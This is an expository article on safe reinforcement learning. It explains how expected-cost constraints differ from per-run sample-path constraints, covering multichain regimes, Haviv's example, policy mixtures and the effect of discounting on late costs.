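# Long-run constraint satisfaction and expected cost in safe reinforcement learning

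## What is being limited: costs, budgets and two kinds of constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the damage or expense the agent may cause. Researchers usually require the cost of the agent's behaviour, averaged over all possible outcomes, to stay below a set amount. A robot can meet this requirement and still exceed the limit throughout one particular deployment. How much protection the limit gives therefore depends on what the average is taken over.

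### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, $s_t$, and chooses an action, $a_t$. The surroundings then move to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where everyone knows what counts as winning but hardly anyone can write down how to do it, so the agent learns by playing.

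In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost $c_t = c(s_t, a_t)$, separate from the reward, that measures undesirable behaviour. The cost must not exceed a budget $d$. In an example from *ActSafe* (2024), a robot's reward is the negative of its distance from a target, and it incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. For the electric car that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe, the cost is the energy used and the budget is the charge left in the battery before the next charging station. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, but all the difficulties that follow can arise with just one.

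If collisions were subtracted from the reward, the designer would have to choose a penalty for each one, in units of distance, before knowing how the trained agent would behave under it. With a budget, the designer states how many collisions are tolerable, and the training process sets the penalty. OpenAI made this case when it released Safety Gym, a suite of 18 test environments: "we don't have to pick trade-offs—instead, we pick outcomes", as quoted by Packt Hub. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration.

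### One stream of costs, three totals

The agent incurs a cost at each step, but the budget is a single number. There are three common ways to combine the costs into one number to compare with the budget.

The discounted sum shrinks each cost by a factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) for every step that passes before it arrives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t .$$

An episode is a run of $H$ steps, after which the environment resets. The episode total is the undiscounted sum of the costs in an episode, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t$. The long-run average is the limit of the average cost per step, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t$, as the number of steps $T$ goes to infinity.

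Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 at step 0, step 10, step 20 and so on, and no cost in between. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted sum is $1/(1 - 0.99^{10})$, or about 10.5. In an episode of 1,000 steps the total is 100. The long-run average is 0.1. A budget of 25 would leave this agent well inside the limit on the discounted sum and four times over it on the episode total. Applied to the long-run average, the same budget would forbid nothing, because no step costs more than 1. So "the cost must stay below 25" means nothing until someone names the aggregate. (Multiplying the discounted sum by $1 - \gamma$ puts it on a per-step scale, and gives 0.105 for this stream. It is not quite 0.1 because early costs weigh more.)

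Published definitions of the constraint vary. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) sets a threshold on a discounted sum of costs and requires the policy to respect it from every starting state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it on the expected sum of costs along a finite trajectory, where the expectation also averages over starting states. Both call the threshold $d$.

All three aggregates also discard the pattern in which costs arrive. A single cost of 100 in an episode would give the same total as a hundred costs of 1. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to the usual measure because it equates rare severe events with frequent mild ones, and they propose tracking how many costly steps occur in a row.

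The long-run average may also fail to exist. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the cost is 0 for one step, 1 for the next two, 0 for the next four, 1 for the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The running average never settles because each block is long enough to shift it substantially. It approaches 1/3 at the ends of the blocks of zeros and 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of ones. The paper's system has infinitely many states, but a very simple system would behave the same way if the policy could count steps and switch between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1 on the same schedule.

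When the running average does not converge, the usual remedy is to use its upper limit, written $\limsup$, which is roughly the highest level the average keeps returning to, however long one waits. For the doubling blocks, the upper limit is 2/3, so the stream correctly counts as breaking a budget of 0.5. Under the lower limit, 1/3, it would have counted as meeting that budget. When the number of states is finite and the policy has finite memory, the running average converges with probability one.

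### Averaging over runs, or binding each one

So far there has been only one stream. In practice chance enters at every step, through the surroundings and often through the policy itself, and the same policy can produce many different streams. A run is one actual history of the agent acting. The expected cost of a policy is the aggregate for a run, averaged over all the runs that the policy could produce. Writing $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for that average, the expected constraint on long-run cost is

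$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d .$$

The sample-path constraint puts the limit on the run:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\!\left(\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t \le d\right) = 1 .$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_\pi$ is the probability over runs of the policy. "With probability one", or "almost surely", means that some runs may break the limit, provided that their combined probability is zero. The two formulas differ in whether the averaging over runs happens before or after the comparison with $d$.

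*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the difference with a file-hosting service. A user has a 20% chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s one. The expected speed is 416 kB/s, which is a sensible measure for the company that runs the server, though no user ever gets that speed. A user cares about the chance of a reasonably fast connection, say 1,500 kB/s or more, which is 20%. If speed is replaced with cost, the company is like the operator of a large fleet of robots, who bears the total cost, while the user is like someone who lives with one of the robots.

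In formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically, Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015) call the two views expectation semantics and satisfaction semantics. Their paper, *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, aims to optimise an expectation while guaranteeing a satisfaction constraint. In one example, a vendor wants the highest expected profit from a customer, subject to the sample-path constraint that catalogues almost surely go out no more often than a set frequency. The paper then relaxes this constraint to hold with 95% probability, so that the best 5% of customers may receive catalogues very often.

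As long as costs are bounded, a policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected constraint with the same budget, because if practically every run ends up at or below $d$, so does their mean. The reverse can fail when runs settle permanently into different patterns of behaviour, some with low costs and others with high costs. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, published by Keith Ross and Ravi Varadarajan in 1989, compared the two constraints and found that they are equivalent for certain classes of problem, but that for "many nontrivial problems" they permit different policies and have different optimal policies. The expected constraint was already the more commonly studied of the two in 1989.

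Most experiments use episodes that end, so the limit as $T$ grows has no direct meaning in them. The natural counterpart of the sample-path constraint is that every episode stays within budget,

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t \le d\right) = 1 ,$$

or, less strictly, that a stated share of episodes does, with $1 - \alpha$ in place of 1 on the right. Other measures also look past the mean, among them the violation rate (the share of evaluation episodes that exceed the budget) and conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost of the worst given fraction of episodes.

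Some papers that use the expected constraint are explicit about its limits. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, states that its requirement does not guarantee that every realised trajectory costs at most $d$. The paper also proves a guarantee that holds "with high probability", which concerns the policies selected during learning. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number that the user sets, every policy the algorithm selects has an expected cost within budget. An individual episode run under one of those policies can still exceed the budget.

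### Three meanings of "long-run"

"Long-run" and "long-term" occur all over this literature, and they do not always refer to the same thing.

In work on sample-path constraints, "long-run" refers to the time average over a run that never ends. Ross and Varadarajan's second paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), requires the long-run average cost to be no greater than a given value with probability one. The formulas above use "long-run" in the same sense.

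Writers on deep reinforcement learning often use "long-term" to refer to the total cost of an episode, as opposed to the cost of a single step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the term this way, although every episode in its model has a fixed finite length. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) likewise contrasts cumulative, long-term constraints with instantaneous ones, such as a torque limit that a robot arm must respect at every moment because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware.

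The remaining use concerns the learner, whose policy keeps changing during training. Theorists add up the violations over the whole process. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) bounds the cumulative violation over $T$ rounds of decisions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, sum violations over $K$ training episodes in two ways. The soft version lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, while the hard version counts only the overshoots. They prove that, for the policies their algorithms return, both sums grow no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues. They add that this does not imply safety in each episode during learning. Each term in their sums is also an expected value for that episode's policy, so even the hard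 version averages over runs.

A single paper can combine these senses. *Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints* (2021) limits expected long-term average costs, which are a property of a fixed policy, and measures its algorithm by "constraint regret", the gap between the costs incurred during learning and the limits.

The expected long-run average deserves some care, because the phrase sounds as though it described what happens to an agent over a long life. It is still an expected cost. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) proves a bound on a quantity that it calls the long-term average cost, defined as

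$$\lim_{H\to\infty} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\left[C_t\right],$$

where $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The proof takes one step at a time. Let $\delta$ bound the chance that an action brings a cost although the method judged it safe, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the method finds no safe action at step $t$. The expected cost of that step is then at most $\delta + \epsilon_t(1-\delta)$, and averaging over steps gives $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run average of the $\epsilon_t$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ that comes to roughly 0.03 per step. The expectation sits inside the sum, so all the averaging over runs has taken place before the averaging over time begins. A small share of runs could cost 0.5 per step indefinitely without contradicting the result.

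### Why the expected constraint became standard

The survey by Wachi and colleagues sorts safe reinforcement learning methods by the constraint each one imposes and finds seven common forms. Its list of representative work shows that researchers have studied some forms more than others.

| Form of constraint | What must hold | Entries in the survey's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cumulative | The mean discounted total cost is within budget | 22 |
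| State | The mean discounted number of visits to unsafe states is within budget | 4 |
| Joint chance | The probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode is below a threshold | 4 |
| Expected instantaneous | At each step, the mean cost is below that step's threshold | 4 |
| Almost surely cumulative | The discounted total cost of an episode is within budget with probability one | 2 |
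| Almost surely instantaneous, fixed threshold | At each step, the cost is below one common threshold with probability one | 8 |
| Almost surely instantaneous, varying threshold | At each step, the cost is below that step's threshold with probability one | 2 |

Of the survey's seven forms, the almost surely cumulative one is closest to the sample-path constraint. It has two entries, while the expected form has 22. None of the seven is a long-run average, because the survey covers only finite episodes. Wachi and colleagues say constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward, and that the choice depends on the application.

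They also prove some relations between the forms, including one that shows when an expected constraint protects individual episodes. The probability that an episode contains at least one visit to an unsafe state is at most the expected number of such visits. If a policy's expected number of collisions per episode is 0.01, the probability that an episode contains a collision is at most 1%. This protection depends on the budget being far below 1. A budget of 25 collisions per episode gives no protection, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

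The popularity of the expected form has a mathematical reason, which is that expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. Both are means of sums over steps, and if the two use the same discount factor they combine into one. For any weight $\lambda$ on cost,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t - \lambda c_t\right)\right].$$

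The right-hand side is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalised reward, $r_t - \lambda c_t$, so any existing algorithm can work on it. The weight $\lambda$, known as the multiplier, still has to be found. Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual rule: after each round of training, add to $\lambda$ a small multiple of the expected cost minus the budget. The multiplier rises while the expected cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

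Small problems with known probabilities can also be solved exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the $x(s,a)$, and the conditions that make a set of shares achievable are also linear. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

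Neither device applies directly to a limit on each run. Whether a run stays within budget is a yes-or-no fact about its whole history, and it can't be split into one term per step. A cost of 1 may fit within the budget early in an episode but exceed it later, depending on how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

Even when the constraint is on an expected cost, maximising a penalised reward is not always enough to find the best permitted policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with an example that has two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right, while one that starts on the right stays there. The main reward is 1 for moving, 1 for being on the right and 0 for staying on the left. A second reward is the same except that moving scores −1, and its mean must be at least zero, which is a cost constraint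 with the sign reversed. Only the first step counts. If 80% of runs start on the left, an agent that never moves satisfies the constraint and earns 0.2 on average, while one that always moves earns 1 and breaks it. The best permitted policy moves from the left a quarter of the time and earns 0.4. It meets the constraint exactly, because the 20% of runs that start on the right score +1 and offset the 20% that move and score −1. No multiplier on the second reward makes this policy the unique optimum. Always moving is best if the multiplier is below 1, always staying is best if it is above 1, and every mixture of the two is equally good if it is exactly 1.

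## Runs that settle into different regimes

If all the runs of a policy have the same long-run average cost, the policy satisfies the expected constraint exactly when it satisfies the sample-path constraint. Whether the runs have the same average cost depends on which regimes they can settle into.

### One regime, one average

A stationary policy uses a fixed rule to choose each action based only on the current state. In *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020) call a state recurrent under such a policy if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient if it might never return. When the number of states is finite, a run eventually leaves the transient states and enters a regime, a set of recurrent states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves.

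Suppose the policy has only one regime. By the ergodic theorem, the average cost per step then converges, with probability one, to the same number on every run. To see why, pick a state in the regime and cut the run into loops, each lasting from one visit to the next. What happens after a visit depends only on the state, so every loop is an independent repeat of the same random experiment. By the law of large numbers, the average cost of the loops settles at its expected value, and so does their average length. Hence

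$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of one loop}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{length of one loop}]} .$$

The steps before the first loop add a finite cost, which has no weight in an average over an endless run.

A delivery robot moves between a clear corridor and a crowded one. At each step it goes from clear to crowded with probability 0.1 and from crowded to clear with probability 0.3, and each step in the crowded corridor costs 1. Nine in ten loops from the clear corridor back to itself last one step, because the robot stays there. The rest pass through the crowded corridor and spend 3⅓ steps there on average. The mean loop therefore costs ⅓ and lasts 1⅓ steps, which gives a long-run average cost of 0.25 per step. Two robots may have different average costs over their first thousand steps, but both averages approach 0.25 in the long run. This policy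 therefore meets both constraints if the budget is 0.3 and violates both if it is 0.2.

Comparisons between policies also hold for single runs. *Sample path optimality for a Markov optimization problem* assumes that every stationary policy has one regime, that costs are bounded and that the averages settle at a uniform rate. Under these assumptions, with probability one and after enough steps, the policy with the lowest expected average cost has a lower average cost on its own run than any stationary policy with a higher expected average.

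### Where several regimes come from

Now let a run end in any one of several regimes. The loop argument still works inside each of them, so a run that enters regime $k$ has a long-run average $f_k$ that belongs to that regime. If $p_k$ is the probability of ending there, the expected constraint is

$$\sum_k p_k f_k \le d ,$$

while the sample-path constraint is $f_k \le d$ for every regime with $p_k > 0$. A costly regime can satisfy the expected constraint if it is rare enough or if the others are cheap enough. Under the sample-path constraint its probability makes no difference unless it is zero.

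Tasks with more than one regime are common. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman’s principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, study an agent that has to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. In their model a run stops for good at either one, so success and failure are separate regimes. Any accident that the agent can't undo has the same effect. Misra et al. point out that much of the work on learning under constraints nevertheless assumes a "unichain" problem, in which no policy has more than one regime. A simple search of the graph of states finds all the regimes of a single policy, but deciding whether *any* policy has two or more is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

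A policy can also create separate regimes in an environment without traps. If an agent could walk between two rooms but its policy is to stay in whichever one it is in, each room is a separate regime. Theorists therefore also classify problems by which states the agent could reach. In a communicating problem, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A weakly communicating problem may also have states that are transient under every policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) classifies every unichain problem as weakly communicating and every weakly communicating problem as multichain. In this usage "multichain" covers all problems, whereas Misra and colleagues keep the word for problems in which some policy has two or more regimes.

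Having several regimes also changes the meaning of a phrase like "the share of time the agent spends in a state". Steady-state planning sets limits on such shares. Atia and colleagues give the example of aircraft maintenance, where the long-run failure rate of parts must stay below a small threshold. They use linear programmes to find stationary policies that provably respect the limits, even in multichain problems. To make this tractable, they search only among policies that, after an initial phase, stay in the problem's terminal components, which are groups of states with no way out. The limits apply to a long-run distribution that weights each component by the probability of ending in it. A plan that meets a 2% threshold could therefore leave a tenth of the aircraft with a failure rate of 11% and the rest with 1%, since $0.1 \times 11 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2$.

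A rare regime is also easy to miss in a few test runs, and an agent that learns during one unending run may experience only the regime it has entered.

### Haviv's example

The best-known illustration comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). From the starting state, each run has a 50% chance of entering regime 1, where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise, the run reaches a state where the agent makes the only decision in the problem. Action a leads to regime 2, where the agent spends 5% of its time in bad states and earns $10 per step. Action b leads to regime 3, where those figures are 10% and $20. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

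Let $f$ be the share of bad time in the runs that reach the later state. The limit requires

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times f \le 0.125, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \le 0.05 .$$

Action a meets this limit exactly. Choosing b with probability $q$ would add $0.025\,q$ to the total, so any $q > 0$ exceeds the limit.

| Choice at the later state | Bad time, regime 1 (half of runs) | Bad time, other half | Average bad time | Average reward per step |
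| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action a | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | $5 |
| Action b | 20% | 10% | 15% | $10 |

Under the only permitted policy, half of the runs thus exceed the limit by more than 50% forever. The policy still satisfies the expected constraint because the other half stay far below the limit. No run spends 12.5% of its time in bad states.

Haviv's own objection was to the decision. If the agent had *started* at the later state with the same 12.5% limit, b would have been within the limit and would have earned twice the reward of a. An agent that arrives there from the original starting state faces the same future, but has to choose a only because of regime 1, which it can no longer enter. This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, according to which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Haviv concluded that sample-path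 constraints don't have this drawback.

The principle matters in practice because many learning algorithms rely on it to choose the best action at each state from estimates of what follows, regardless of how the agent got there. Misra and colleagues try to preserve the method by giving each state its own multiplier, and their calculation selects b. But b still produces 15% from the starting state, as their earlier arithmetic shows. In the later calculation they compare the limit with regime 1's contribution alone, $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and leave out the 0.05 from the other branch. Their policy therefore meets the limit when measured from the later state but not from the start, and I don't think that resolves the problem. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) have a related aim for safety-critical robots. They seek a deterministic policy that is best from every state at once under a probabilistic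 constraint, but warn that this combination can make learning unstable.

### The limit that remains

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, answer that action a *is* optimal at the later state, though for a different problem. On the way there, part of the limit has gone to regime 1, and the policy is optimal for what remains. If a run reaches the later state with probability $p$, and the runs that go elsewhere have an average cost of $\bar f$, the remaining limit is

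$$d_{\text{later}} = \frac{d - (1-p)\,\bar f}{p} .$$

For Haviv's numbers this is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$, the same 5% as before. Chong and colleagues prove the general result for policies that satisfy a set of optimality conditions, including a Bellman equation with a multiplier on the cost.

This saves the principle in a form that Haviv would probably have disliked, as they admit, and they supply an example that makes the trouble plainer. A person buys a lottery ticket that wins with probability $\varepsilon$. The bad states are those in which the person is broke, and their expected share of time must not exceed 0.3. A loser can buy a yacht or not. Buying it leads to a regime with a share of 0.4, so the loser has to go without, which brings the share down to 0.2. A winner can save the money or squander it. The remaining limit after a win is

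$$0.3 + 0.1\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right) .$$

The limit on how often a winner can be broke loosens as wins become rarer. Chong and colleagues state that squandering is optimal for $\varepsilon < 1/11$. That threshold is sufficient but not sharp, since the formula gives a limit of 1.3 at 1/11 and no one can be broke more than 100% of the time. The limit reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = 1/8$. A direct calculation confirms this. If a winner is always broke and losers are broke 20% of the time, the average is $\varepsilon + 0.2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is at most 0.3 when $\varepsilon \le 1/8$. For a one-in-a-million win the formula gives a limit of about 100,000, so the winner can do anything, because winners are too few to noticeably affect the average.

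The lottery example shows a safety risk for robots if the win is replaced with an accident-prone location. If only one deployment in a thousand leads there, an expected-cost constraint with a little slack permits any behaviour in that location.

The sample-path constraint rules out squandering. In a variant where winners and losers both decide about a yacht, only the winner may buy one. Haviv's original problem, however, has no feasible policy under this constraint, because half of all runs enter regime 1 whatever the agent does, and 20% is over the limit. Chatterjee and colleagues study a weaker requirement, in which a stated share of runs must respect the limit. Haviv's problem then has a solution, action b, if the share is 50%, but none if it is 51%. Chatterjee and colleagues show that with a share below 100% the best policy can need both memory and randomness, although it can still be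 computed in polynomial time when there is one reward.

Chong and colleagues prefer another remedy. They argue that constraints "should apply only to those things over which we have control". At the later state the agent cannot influence regime 1, so the designer should apply the limit only to regimes 2 and 3. Both actions then satisfy the 12.5% limit, and b is better wherever the run begins.

How convincing this is depends on what the limit is for. It seems right as a standard for judging the agent's conduct, since nothing the agent does at the later state can make regime 1 worse, but it isn't enough as a limit on harm, because the people affected by regime 1 still live with 20% and the average over all runs rises to 15%. A fleet operator might still want the lucky robots to be extra careful to compensate for the unlucky ones, but the owner of a lucky robot gains nothing from that. The remedy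 is also incomplete once the agent can influence its chance of entering regime 1. The agent then has some control at the starting state, and someone has to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

### Near-optimal policies without memory

In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), Ross and Varadarajan found that the sample-path and expected constraints are equivalent for some classes of problem and different for others. They proved that communicating problems have nearly optimal stationary policies under the sample-path constraint, provided some policy satisfies it, and gave a linear-programming method for constructing them. Under the expected constraint, they noted, there is in general no nearly optimal stationary policy. Their 1991 paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extended the sample-path result to every problem with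 finitely many states and actions. The proof divides the states into the largest possible recurrent classes and a remainder of transient states, which suits a constraint that applies separately to each class where a run can settle.

A small example shows why the policies are only nearly optimal. An agent can work in a noisy room, where every step costs 1, or rest in a quiet room, where steps cost nothing. Each step of work earns 1, while resting and walking out of a room earn nothing. The budget is 0.5 per step. A stationary policy that leaves each room with probability 0.01 per step divides its time equally between them, so every run averages a cost of 0.5 and earnings of 0.495 per step. With a probability of 0.001, it earns 0.4995. The earnings approach 0.5 but never reach it, because at probability 0 the agent never changes rooms. Runs then settle into two separate regimes, and those in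 the noisy room cost 1 per step forever.

A policy with memory can reach 0.5 by staying one step in each room, then two steps in each, then three, and so on. The share of time spent walking tends to zero, and the stays lengthen slowly enough for the running average to converge. It would not converge if each stay were twice as long as the last. Similarly, Brázdil and colleagues prove that in problems with several long-run averages, a policy may need unlimited memory to attain a given combination of values on individual runs, but memoryless randomised policies can come arbitrarily close.

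Stationary policies can fail drastically under the expected constraint. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it can wait or try. Each try has a 10% chance of moving it out of that state, in which case it ends permanently in a hazard with probability $\beta$ or at the goal with probability $1-\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the probability of ending in the hazard must be at most 0.09. (A run that enters the hazard stays there, so this probability is also the expected long-run share of time in it.) A stationary policy that ever tries will keep trying until it leaves the waiting state, so its probability of ending in the hazard is 0.1, which is too high. The only stationary policy that meets the constraint always waits, so it never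 reaches the goal.

Now suppose the agent chooses at random, once at the start, either to try until something happens, with probability 0.9, or to wait for ever, with probability 0.1. The hazard probability falls to $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, within the limit, and the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.81. Omidi and colleagues prove that the advantage over every permitted stationary policy can be arbitrarily close to 1. The agents that try still face a 10% risk, and the average risk is lower only because the others never leave the waiting state.

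### Drawing one policy at the start

In an external mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it forever. This can produce different regimes even when the environment does not. Suppose a cautious policy costs 0.05 per step on every run, a reckless one costs 0.45 per step on every run, and the budget is 0.1. A mixture that picks the reckless policy with probability 1/8 has an expected cost of $\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.45 = 0.1$ per step. It meets the expected constraint, but on average one run in eight costs 4.5 times the budget for as long as it lasts. The ergodic theorem applies to each policy but not to the mixture, because the agent's behavior depends on the initial draw throughout the run.

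In a unichain problem there is a simple repair. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of time, averaged over the mixture, that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. A stationary policy that chooses $a$ in $s$ with probability

$$\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

has the same shares, and hence the same average cost and reward. The difference is that every run now costs 0.1. Chance enters at each step instead of once, so it evens out over the run.

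In multichain problems the formula can fail because, as Omidi and colleagues point out, a stationary policy need not produce the shares from which it was built. Their waiting agent is an example. The obstacle is traps. Where the agent can always get back, a suitable policy can usually achieve within one run what a mixture achieves across many. *On the empirical state–action frequencies in Markov decision processes under general policies* (2005) describes a polytope of such shares for weakly communicating problems and proves that, for each point in it, some policy has observed shares that converge to that point. Brázdil and colleagues establish a corresponding link between what the expected and per-run objectives can achieve when every state is reachable from every other. In problems like these, letting some runs exceed the budget for ever does not increase the achievable long-run reward.

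Mixtures remain convenient for theory. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, ask how many samples from a simulator an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy under a long-run constraint. In each round their algorithm computes the best deterministic policy for the current multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier. Its output is an external mixture of the policies from all the rounds, each with equal probability. They compare it with the best possible mixture, which never needs more than two policies. (Their constraint is a floor on something desirable, not a ceiling on cost, but this only reverses the sign.)

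They treat two standards of compliance. Under "relaxed" feasibility the output may miss the floor by $\varepsilon$, and the number of samples grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $B$ bounds the expected time a policy takes to enter a regime, and $H$ bounds how much the starting state can matter to the accumulated totals. Under "strict" feasibility the output must meet the floor exactly, and the bound is larger by a factor of $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is a margin by which some policy is known to clear the floor. With a margin of 0.1 the factor is 100. All that extra sampling makes the *average* of the mixture exact. Each run still follows a single policy from the collection, and "strict" feasibility places no separate limit on how far that policy falls short.

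### Limits on what is still to come

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a constraint between the two. They keep the expectation but apply it afresh at every point of the run. After any history $h$ that has a positive probability of occurring and ends in state $s$, the expected discounted cost from then on has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_{t+k} \,\middle|\, h\right] \le \theta(s) ,$$

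where $t$ is the present step and $\theta(s)$ is a threshold that the designer sets for each state. One of their motivating cases is a robot that has just entered a narrow passage near people. A low expected collision risk at the time of deployment is little comfort if the risk from that position onward is high.

If every state has the same threshold, $d/(1-\gamma)$, the requirement implies the sample-path constraint with budget $d$. If $V_t$ is the expected discounted cost from step $t$ onward, the cost of step $t$ is, on average, $V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}$. Chance deviations from this average cancel over a long run, so the long-run average cost is $1-\gamma$ times the average of the $V_t$, which is at most $d$. This also holds for external mixtures, because the agent's behaviour gradually reveals which policy it drew, and the expected onward cost adjusts to match.

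Under the new constraint, stationary policies can earn less than policies with memory. In one example, runs start in either of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where a final action earns 1 and costs 1. The cost threshold is 0 for one starting state and 1 everywhere else. A stationary policy's choice at the third state can't depend on where the run began, so it always has to decline the action and earns nothing. A policy with memory can take the action in the half of runs that began in the other starting state. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. For policies with memory, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. The resulting policy's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and its cost exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$.

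The algorithm computes, for every state, the set of reward and cost pairs that a permitted policy could achieve from there. It begins with sets that are certainly too large and shrinks them until they stop changing. During a run, the agent needs to store only one pair, its current target, which it updates after each step. The method requires known transition probabilities, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of separate costs, so it cannot yet be used to train a large policy.

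If the threshold in Haviv's problem is set to the equivalent of 12.5% in every state, no policy satisfies the onward constraint, just as none satisfies the sample-path constraint. But thresholds can differ between states, so a designer could allow action b by permitting about 20% in regime 1, 15% at the starting state and 12.5% at the later state, ignoring small differences due to discounting. The designer would have to specify the 20% for regime 1, which the original limit of 12.5% hid.

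## Costs that arrive late: discounting and short horizons

Most algorithms apply a discounted cost constraint only once, from the starting state. A cost that begins late in a run therefore has almost no effect on whether a policy satisfies the constraint, even if every run incurs it. Gan and Mandal's constraint also uses a discounted cost, but it limits the long-run average because it applies again at every point of the run.

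Suppose a policy costs nothing for 500 steps and then costs 1 at every step forever. With a discount of 0.99, its discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=500}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{500}}{1-0.99} \approx 0.66 .$$

Suppose each collision costs 1 and no step can cost more than 1. A policy that avoids collisions for long enough, then causes one at every step, has a discounted sum below 1 but a long-run average of 1, the worst possible. A policy that causes a collision only at the first step has a discounted sum of 1 and a long-run average of 0, so it is the more costly policy by the discounted measure.

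### The effective horizon

With a discount of 0.99, the discounted sum equals the expected total cost of a run that has a 1% chance of ending after each step. Such a run lasts 100 steps on average. This mean length, called the effective horizon, is $1/(1-\gamma)$ in general. For a robot that takes ten actions per second, 100 steps is ten seconds. Half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps, and only 0.7% falls after step 500. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, point out that discounting in effect turns a continuing task into an episodic one, which is a particular problem when actions have delayed effects. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, point out that a discounted cost favors policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

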